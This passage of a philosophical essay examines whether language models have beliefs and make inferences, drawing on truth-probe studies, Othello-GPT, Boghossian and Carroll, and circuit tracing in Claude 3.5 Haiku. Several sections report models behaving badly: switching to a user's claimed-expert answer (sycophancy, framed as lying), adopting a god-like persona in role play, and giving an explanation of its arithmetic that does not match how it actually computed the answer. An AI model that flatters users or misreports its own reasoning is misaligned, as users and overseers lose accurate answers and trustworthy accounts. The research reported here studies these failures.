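They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Perhaps most of the few remaining empty squares are legal anyway, so a simpler calculation is enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game. This suggests that the model combines several methods, and that a system can use a representation for part of a task without depending on it for everything.

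Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the search for a board in seven other language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered it with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Othello-GPT doesn't just store its internal board but uses it to predict moves, so errors in the board can lead to wrong moves. Yet the model uses the board for nothing else, so on Dennett's view it would be a very thin case of belief.

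### Can a next-word predictor track truth?

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Othello-GPT supports Herrmann and Levinstein's reply that a system's training goal doesn't settle how it reaches that goal. It was trained only to predict the next move, and it learned to do so by keeping track of the board.

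A sceptic can answer that Othello is a special case. The legal moves depend entirely on the board, so any successful predictor needs the information the board contains. Human writing doesn't depend on the truth in this way. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions.

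Truth could still help prediction indirectly. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on artificial data which suggest that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has been reliable so far, its next statement is probably true. This explains how a next-word predictor could come to track truth, but it also suggests that a truth probe may instead detect what the text treats as true, since that is most useful for prediction. What a novel or a piece of propaganda treats as true may be false.

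### Finding a truth direction without any answers

Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false, without giving the probe any correct answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. For "Are cats mammals?", for example, exactly one of the two answers is true. The probe gives the first statement a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the second a probability *p*⁻. The researchers subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements and all the "no" statements separately, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Training then looks for the weights that give the smallest average value of

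*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but if it gives 0.5 twice, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

This method was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over ten sets of questions and five models. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with the correct answers was right 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put several wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1 per cent without the wrong answers and 83.8 with them, which suggests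 that the correct answers were still in the model's activations when its output was wrong.

The method's weakness is that many properties besides truth belong to exactly one statement in each pair. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being believed by most Westerners, and being both true and easy to verify. A probe that detected either property could have a very low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since swapping the two leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose the labelling without knowing the answers.

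### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. They require this because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on misleading text might reasonably believe many falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

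In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements and got high accuracy on their own data. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data had no negated sentences, and added some. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even after some training on other negated sentences. So the probes met the accuracy standard on the original data but failed the coherence standard. Coherence requires readings that are consistent across negation and rephrasing, and that extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't give both answers a high probability.

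Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe handles negation depends on which layer it reads. They trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They measured how often each probe scored a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every pair is the wrong way round. The layer 4 probe was almost perfect on statements like those it was trained on, but on negated statements the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, making the same mistake as the probe with two activations in the table above. Probes trained on the same simple statements in the middle layers handled negation well. If other models are similar, a probe can fail on negation because it reads an early layer, even though the model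 may represent truth in a later one.

### Does one direction work for every subject?

Uniformity requires a probe to work across subjects, so that one trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers or people. The requirement is partly practical, because without it nobody could use a probe to find out what a model believes about a new subject. Critics can reasonably object that we credit people with beliefs without asking whether their brains store beliefs about cities and numbers in the same format. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth.

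Poulis and colleagues tested uniformity by making the statements harder while using the same facts. One example was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a single city made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question.

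The failures with sums don't necessarily count against the idea that models have beliefs. Someone who reads "(37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13" has no opinion about it until they have worked it out, and the model may not have done so by the last token. The lists of cities are harder to explain this way, since the 0.82 shows that information about the right answer was there. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions correctly, and tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

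Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others but failed on a sixth set, meant to capture flattery. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. The set paired each case in which the model switched to the user's answer with one in which it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at telling these cases apart.

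Ying and colleagues describe the switched answers as lies. But a model might also have accepted the answer because an expert gave it, which is sometimes sensible. It would then represent both the switched and unswitched answers as true, and a truth probe could not distinguish them.

They got a similar score, about 0.55, in a test where the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe that still tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that detected whether the model was following instructions should have scored near 1, so neither description fits the result.

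A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one. So a probe's failure to carry over from one subject to another doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because training on one subject may find only a mixture of general and subject-specific directions. But a probe that works on every set it was trained on might still fail on a new one.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

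The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. Normally it answers "the umbrella". If an engineer changed the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe classified the sentence as false, and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the belief about umbrellas.

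Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried a simpler intervention in 2023. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations along a truth direction, and measured the change in the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". Herrmann and Levinstein consider this the right sort of test, but a limited one. We know what a model playing a board game should do once the board has changed, but the right response to a changed belief depends on what else the system is trying to do, since liars also use true beliefs to achieve their goals.

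Ying and colleagues did a related experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along truth directions specific to a single subject raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5 per cent on average. Pushing them along the direction that worked across all subjects lowered it by about 7 per cent. These small effects mostly changed how confident the model was, not which answer was more probable.

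This is a problem for the hope that a single representation will meet all four standards, because the direction that best met the standard of uniformity pushed the model towards wrong answers, while most of the specific directions pushed it towards right ones. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. They also give an explanation that is less damaging to that hope, which is that the test asked only about facts, while the general direction included information about flattery that had little to do with those questions. Consistent with this, the direction specific to flattery lowered the ratio even more than the general one.

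### Opposite day and the guru

Lampinen and colleagues studied whether a truth direction keeps its meaning during a conversation. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each paired with both possible answers. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the false answer to every question. After a few examples, the probe's readings reversed, and it classified the false answers as factual.

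They suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer was expected rather than which was true. So they trained a new one on data that also included opposite-day examples, labelled by what was true, and replayed some longer conversations to the model. In one, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Another was about whether the model is conscious. In both, the probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

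Lampinen and colleagues think it is more likely that the model was playing a role than that the conversation had changed its mind. When they gave it a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A person who had really changed their mind wouldn't change it back every time the other person spoke. When the model had only told a story, such as one about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed.

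An actor who plays a guru can say false things about chakras without believing them, because the actor has beliefs that don't change with the part. It is unclear whether Gemma has similar beliefs. The steady readings for general facts don't settle this, since a guru would also know that sound can't travel through a vacuum. A direction whose readings stayed correct on the topic of the role play would be better evidence. Such a direction may exist, since Lampinen and colleagues didn't include role-play conversations in the probe's training. They also took their readings after supplying the answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have used the state they measured to choose an answer.

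Herrmann and Levinstein decided not to add stability over time as a fifth standard, partly because researchers had hardly begun to measure it, but they thought it might be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation. Gemma's readings on consciousness and chakras lacked that stability, so if they measure beliefs at all, the beliefs seem to belong to the character the model is playing.

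## Achilles and the Tortoise: what makes a step from one state to another an inference

A truth probe reads one statement at a time. Suppose its readings show that a model represents it as true that it rained last night and that the streets are wet if it rained, and a moment later that it also represents the streets as wet. The model may have concluded the third statement from the first two, or the third state may only have come after the others, as one song follows another on a record. Philosophers use "inference" only for the first case. Engineers use the word for any running of a trained network, so their usage doesn't settle which case this is.

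Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, shows how hard it is to say what makes a step from one state to another an inference. The dialogue is now a classic, but Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime. Logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

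### The Tortoise's demand

Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise asks him to write down part of a proof from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles and the Tortoise agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not yet have to accept Z. One grants that Z must be true if A and B are, but doesn't accept A and B. The other accepts A and B, but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

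Achilles asks it to accept the claim that the second reader lacks. The Tortoise agrees, provided he writes it in his notebook:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, and the Tortoise asks why. He answers that Z follows, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. But this is a new claim, and someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is correct. The Tortoise is willing to grant it too, once he has written it down:

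- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

Achilles says that if the Tortoise still refused to accept Z, logic would take it by the throat and force it to. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells it is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E to the list, the claim that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are. At the end of *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, some months later, he is still writing, and the Tortoise counts 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

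The Tortoise accepts every sentence that Achilles offers, but it never infers Z from them. Each time Achilles tries to get it to do so, he adds another sentence, and then needs a further one to connect the longer list to Z. So following a rule can't always consist in believing it, because a person would then need a second rule to apply the first, a third to apply the second, and so on. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

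A programmer can reproduce the problem with a simple theorem prover, a program that stores formulas and derives new ones from them. Its code contains modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Given the two premises about rain, it adds "the streets are wet" to its store. If the programmer deletes the rule from the code and instead stores the formula "if P, and if P then Q, then Q", the program derives nothing. A programmer can store any particular rule as data, but the program can use it only if the code still contains some rule for doing so.

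### Boghossian's taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asks what it takes to infer from the two premises about rain that the streets are wet. It isn't enough to think of the premises and then the conclusion, or even for the premises to cause the conclusion. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

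Boghossian argues that we can't exclude such cases just by requiring the premises to cause the conclusion directly. His example is a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. Nothing like the coffee comes between the two thoughts, but he still isn't inferring, because he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of other people's suffering.

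So Boghossian proposes the taking condition, which says that a person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The condition explains why the depressive isn't inferring, but Boghossian denies that it solves the problem of deviant causes, since the taking must also cause the conclusion in the right way. Someone might take the premises to support the conclusion, faint from excitement, hit their head, and believe the conclusion only because of the blow.

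The condition has some independent support. A mathematician should be disturbed to learn that the premises of a proof don't guarantee its conclusion, but a scientist who meant only to show that something was probable need not be. They seem to differ in how they took their premises to support their conclusions. The condition also explains why almost nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Without a proof, an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

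It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that one judgment justifies another, it seems too sophisticated for children. Boghossian imagines a boy, Luke, playing hide-and-seek. Luke reasons that Drew wouldn't have left his bicycle against the tree if he were hiding behind it, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke may have no concept of justification. If taking is instead a belief that the streets are wet if both premises are true, it is the same kind of claim as Carroll's C, and treating it as another premise starts the regress. We could call it a background belief, one on which the conclusion isn't based, but this relies on the idea of a conclusion being based on a belief, which an account of inference has to explain.

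Boghossian also considers the idea that people infer from whatever premises they would give as their reasons if asked. He objects that an answer given later may be good evidence of why a person believed something, but it can't make it true that they based the belief on those premises at the time. The objection matters for language models because they will give reasons for almost anything on request.

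Boghossian is most attracted to the idea that inferring is following a rule. Someone whose policy is to answer every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, which looks like taking. But if the rule guides them because they have it in mind, they must work out that this is an email and that the rule therefore requires a reply. Working that out is itself an inference, so explaining inference as rule-following would be circular. If they are merely disposed to reply, they no longer seem to be treating the email as a reason. Boghossian concludes that following a rule is a basic relation that we cannot analyse further. He suggests that reasoning may then be as hard to fit into a scientific view of nature as consciousness is.

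This gives an engineer no way to check whether a machine meets the condition. A pocket calculator that displays 12 after someone enters 7 + 5 presumably doesn't, since only its user takes the answer to be correct. A theorem prover is a harder case. Many provers print a note beside each new formula, such as "from 1 and 2 by modus ponens", which looks like a record of taking, but often the program would derive the same formula with the notes switched off. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who argues that robots can't reason because they can't ask whether two propositions are consistent and attend to the answer out of a desire to get their beliefs right. A theorem prover can check whether two formulas are consistent, but it has no such desire.

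Other philosophers would rather give up the condition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, agrees that unconscious mechanisms couldn't satisfy it and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, without trying to show that it is incoherent.

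### Rules built into the architecture

*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) begins with inferences that people make without noticing. Someone absorbed in Descartes doesn't consciously hear the front door, but then finds that they believe their roommate is home. The landlord is usually the one who comes in, but they know he is abroad. If they had merely associated the sound of the door with a person, they would have thought of the landlord.

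They also cite a 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, whereas modus ponens leads only from p to q.

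On their account, a step from state A to state B is a "bare inferential transition" if and only if it meets three conditions:

- A and B are discursive, which means that they consist of parts put together as the words of a sentence are. You can cut up a picture of a banana anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene, but a sentence has only certain meaningful parts.
- A rule is built into the system's architecture, and A and B fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged.
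- No other factor is responsible for the step. If a blow to the head makes someone think that Bob Dylan is Jesus, they haven't inferred it, whatever they were thinking before.

A rule is built into a system's architecture if, barring breakdowns, a state that fits the first half of the rule always leads to one that fits the second. Nothing in the system has to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. The theorem prover with modus ponens in its code works this way.

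The rule must also be logical, meaning that it ignores what the states are about. A machine with a built-in step from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, because its rule applies only to rain and streets. The calculator probably fails this test too, because its rules are about numbers. Besides, "7 + 5" doesn't claim anything, so it can't serve as a premise.

The theorem prover meets all three conditions, if we count its formulas as mental representations. It can derive "this wug is a blicket" from suitable premises even though nothing connects its symbols with wugs or blickets. Similarly, Boghossian says he can confidently infer that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface while knowing very little about what either term means. But people also have many thoughts they do understand, and the prover may have none. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that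 the states are thoughts and ask which steps between them are inferences, so we can't use their account to determine whether the prover believes its formulas.

They add a richer kind of inference for steps that the thinker would endorse by thinking "P, therefore Q". Their example of someone who lacks it is a logician who rejects modus ponens, though the rule is built into her mind. She believes the premises and finds herself believing the conclusion, but rejects the step between them. Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* starts from the observation that it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to infer something while judging that inference to be bad. The logician does this whenever she uses the rule. Something seems wrong with her, and the built-in rule alone doesn't explain what.

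### The lioness and the giraffe

Cameron Buckner developed a third account partly because the first two seem to exclude animals and infants. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, retell his example of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a kick can kill them. These lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick, so a lioness who sees one there treats it as prey. On Buckner's view, she makes the most basic kind of inference when she judges that the situation is similar to earlier ones and acts on that judgment, without applying a rule. Such inferences can be wrong. If a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe's legs, she will make the same judgment and get kicked.

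Buckner therefore rejects any sharp boundary between inference and association. The calculator and the theorem prover do badly on his account, because neither learns from experience or compares new cases with old ones. An image classifier does much better, because it learns from labelled photographs and sorts new ones by their resemblance to them. So the theorem prover meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions but fails Buckner's, and the classifier does the opposite. Asking whether a language model infers is therefore asking at least two questions. A model learns from examples, as the lioness does, and it can also follow arguments about subjects it has not encountered before.

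### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use the idea of correct inference to argue that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all. Gottlieb and colleagues set out the argument for language models in general:

- R1: If language models think, they are rational.
- R2: If language models think, they are not rational.
- So language models do not think.

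The argument is valid, because a model that thinks would have to be both rational and not rational. A system is rational in this sense if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it reaches.

The case for R2 is that a model's premises would always be about which words tend to occur together. Statistics about the word "Paris" don't support a conclusion about the city. The model's conclusions might also be about words, and then it could infer correctly, but only about words.

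This assumes that a system trained on text can only have beliefs about text. Othello-GPT, which learned to keep track of a board from lists of moves alone, is evidence against this. A defender of R2 can answer that a list of moves completely determines the board, while no amount of text completely determines the facts about Paris. But a model can still have some beliefs about Paris, and most of its inferences about Paris can be correct, even if the text doesn't completely determine the facts.

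Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives a different reason for doubting that models are rational. He argues that a next-word predictor's probabilities about the world are bound to be incoherent, so someone could offer it a set of bets that together guarantee it a loss. That would be a real limit, but people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and R2 requires a model to get most of its inferences wrong.

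To support R1, Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is such an irrational one. They regard R1 as generally true, allowing for the mistakes that psychologists regularly find in human reasoning.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that an irrational system must think, because irrationality requires making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and inferring is a kind of thinking. A mathematics teacher who marks a step as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues add that the accounts of Boghossian, of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and of Buckner all allow for bad inferences, such as the lioness's mistake in Buckner's account.

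They conclude that R1 is false, but this doesn't follow. "If language models think, they are rational" and "if language models are irrational, they think" can both be true, as long as language models aren't irrational. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that, because on their view a model doesn't think, and only something that thinks can be irrational. The reply does show that the idea of a thinker who always reasons badly isn't contradictory, so R1 needs a further argument. Davidson could provide one, since he argued that we can make sense of a false belief only against a background of mostly true ones.

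### Can an argument change what a model concludes?

Gottlieb and colleagues also doubt that language models infer, but they suggest that a mind could think purely by association, with one thought leading to another because the two are linked, as "unscrupulous" makes some people think of lawyers. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only this way.

Their test comes from psychology. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomit. You later learn that someone had poisoned it and that the fish itself was harmless, but the smell still makes you feel sick, because associations don't respond to reasons. Psychologists weaken associations through extinction, presenting one item repeatedly without the other, as when a bell rings again and again and no food follows, or through counterconditioning, pairing the item with something of the opposite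 value. According to the test, if a step from one thought to another can be changed directly only by these two methods, and not by giving the thinker a reason, it is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues describe four ways of changing what a model writes. The first is further pre-training. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". If it is then trained on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop doing this, which they regard as extinction. The second is fine-tuning on human ratings, which they compare to counterconditioning. A model that calls users' questions stupid gets low scores until it stops. The third is adjusting a setting such as the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely words. They set this aside because it doesn't act on any particular step,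 just as an electrode in the brain could disrupt inferences and associations alike.

The fourth is conversation, which they admit is the hardest case for them. If a user gives a model the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 and asks what 4 leads to, it can answer 9, apparently by working out a rule. They grant that this looks like learning, and not much like association. But a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. They argue that to act for a reason, one has to believe it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its parameters. They conclude that nothing a user types can become a belief, so it can't be the model's reason either.

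If a user tells a present-day model that a certain shop dyes all its bananas red, and asks what colour a banana from the shop will be, the model will normally say red, although its training overwhelmingly linked bananas with yellow. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use a very similar case to show what inference is. If you learn that bananas are really red, and that the yellow ones you have seen were an elaborate prank, you stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. If this change would count as a response to evidence in a person, we need a good argument to deny that it does in a model.

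The fact that a model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation isn't enough to show that it can't be moved by reasons. A woman who can no longer form lasting memories might follow an argument, see that it is sound and change her answer, then forget all of it an hour later. She was still moved by a reason during the conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and a passing judgment could be in a model's activations. Their argument would also apply however well a model responded to arguments, because its parameters would be fixed in every case, so it gives us no way to distinguish between models that behave differently in conversation.

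Another defence of their conclusion is that the words "dyes" and "red" may only be a stronger cue, which makes "red" a more likely answer. A changed answer alone doesn't rule this out. The model in Ying and colleagues' flattery experiment sometimes gave way to a claim of expertise with no argument behind it. If a model gives way as easily to a bad argument as to a good one, its changes of answer are poor evidence of inference.

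The two explanations predict different answers when the words stay nearly the same but their logical relation changes. If the user says that the shop dyes its signs red and leaves its bananas alone, a system that relied on the words as cues would still tend to answer "red", while one that followed the argument would say "yellow". Reverberi's experiment used the same kind of contrast, in which p leads to q but q does not lead to p. Made-up words such as "wug" and "blicket" would make the comparison stricter, since a model can't have learned associations between them. Researchers can also look for the intermediate step inside the model, as they have done for one two-step answer.

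Success on such tests would count against pure association, but it wouldn't satisfy Boghossian, who could say that the model's answers follow the argument without the model taking the premises to support the conclusion. Buckner would object to asking whether the model associates or infers. If inference is a refined form of association, showing that a language model associates leaves open how refined its associations are.

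## Two answers traced inside a language model: inference and the reasons given for it

An observer who sees only a question and an answer often can't tell whether a language model worked the answer out or remembered it. A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may have just associated "Dallas" with "Austin". Asking the model how it reached its answer doesn't help much, because a system trained on human writing will produce a plausible explanation in either case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, and compared them with the model's written explanations.

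### How the tracing works

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so researchers can't just label the neurons and watch them. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce the output of the small networks in the original model's layers. The replacement model has far more units, called features, than the original has neurons, but only a few are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and researchers label each one by reading passages in which it is active.

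For a given prompt, Lindsey and colleagues calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens the others and the final answer. The result, which they call an attribution graph, is a network of causes that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. They remove the weaker connections and group features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, which never matches the original exactly. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference with correction terms, which nobody can interpret, and they copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original and checking whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They choose the groups and labels before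 they see these results. Some changes in the other features follow automatically from the way they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the answer.

The researchers report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes, and even the graphs for these capture only a small part of what the model does. Each example is good evidence that a mechanism exists in this model, but it doesn't show how common that mechanism is.

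### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, these activate features that favour "Austin". But the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to infer the answer and recall it at the same time.

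When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, recorded which features stood for California, and substituted these for the Texas features while the model processed the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Replacement features that didn't stand for American states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

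The prompt still mentioned Dallas when the model answered "Sacramento". If the direct connection from Dallas to Austin had been enough to determine the answer, the model would still have answered "Austin". So the answer depended on the step through Texas, which the correct answer alone could not have shown. This dependence doesn't show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion, as Boghossian requires for inference.

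### What a belief rests on

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe this only because she dislikes his accent. Her belief isn't based on the good reasons she has, so most philosophers would say she isn't justified in holding it the way she does.

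On a causal account, a belief rests on a reason if the reason helps to produce or sustain it in the right way. The juror would have believed in the defendant's guilt even if the evidence had been weak, so her belief doesn't rest on the evidence. Boghossian's cases of deviant causes show a difficulty with the words "in the right way", but the account still suggests an experiment, changing the reason to see whether the belief changes too. Nobody can do this neatly with a juror, but Lindsey and colleagues did it with a language model's representation of Texas.

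The philosopher Keith Lehrer challenged the causal account with the story of a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The reading leads him to re-examine the evidence, and he finds a complicated argument for his client's innocence. He sees that the argument is sound, but his conviction still comes from the tarot reading. Lehrer thought the lawyer nevertheless knows his client is innocent, and concluded that a reason can justify a belief without causing it. Defenders of the causal account answer that the lawyer has an excellent reason for his belief but doesn't hold it for that reason.

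On the causal account, the answer "Austin" rests partly on Texas and partly on a remembered link between Dallas and Austin. A person's belief can also have two grounds, as when they believe it is raining both because they hear it on the roof and because a friend has just come in wet. A harder problem is that reasons are normally propositions, such as that Dallas is in Texas, while the features are labelled only "Texas". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, which is the internal activity with causes and effects, from its content, which is what it represents. The paper treats it as an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. The interventions show that activity standing for Texas affected the answer. Saying that the model represented Dallas as being in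 Texas is a further interpretation, though a natural one.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route finds the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

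The last-digit feature is also active when the model reads a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year, so it isn't part of a stored answer to this one sum. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

After the model answered 95, they also asked it how it got there. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same two routes as before. The model's explanation is right that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

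Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the method taught in schools. To do sums, it developed its own method as training adjusted its parameters in whatever way made its answers more accurate, and nothing required that method to match the one in its explanations.

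This casts some doubt on correct explanations too. If the model explained "Austin" by writing that Dallas is in Texas, the explanation would correctly describe an important part of its calculation. But people explain such answers in the same way, so the model could have learned to write this by imitating them. The explanation would then be accurate only because the model's method happened to resemble theirs.

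On the causal account, the model based its answer, 95, on an estimate and a last digit. Together these support the answer well, so the model had good reasons for it but gave different ones. Someone who thinks a reason must be one the thinker can give would say the model had no reason for 95 when it answered. Either way, describing the carrying method afterwards doesn't make it the basis for the answer. Boghossian made the same point about people.

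### When the reasoning comes first

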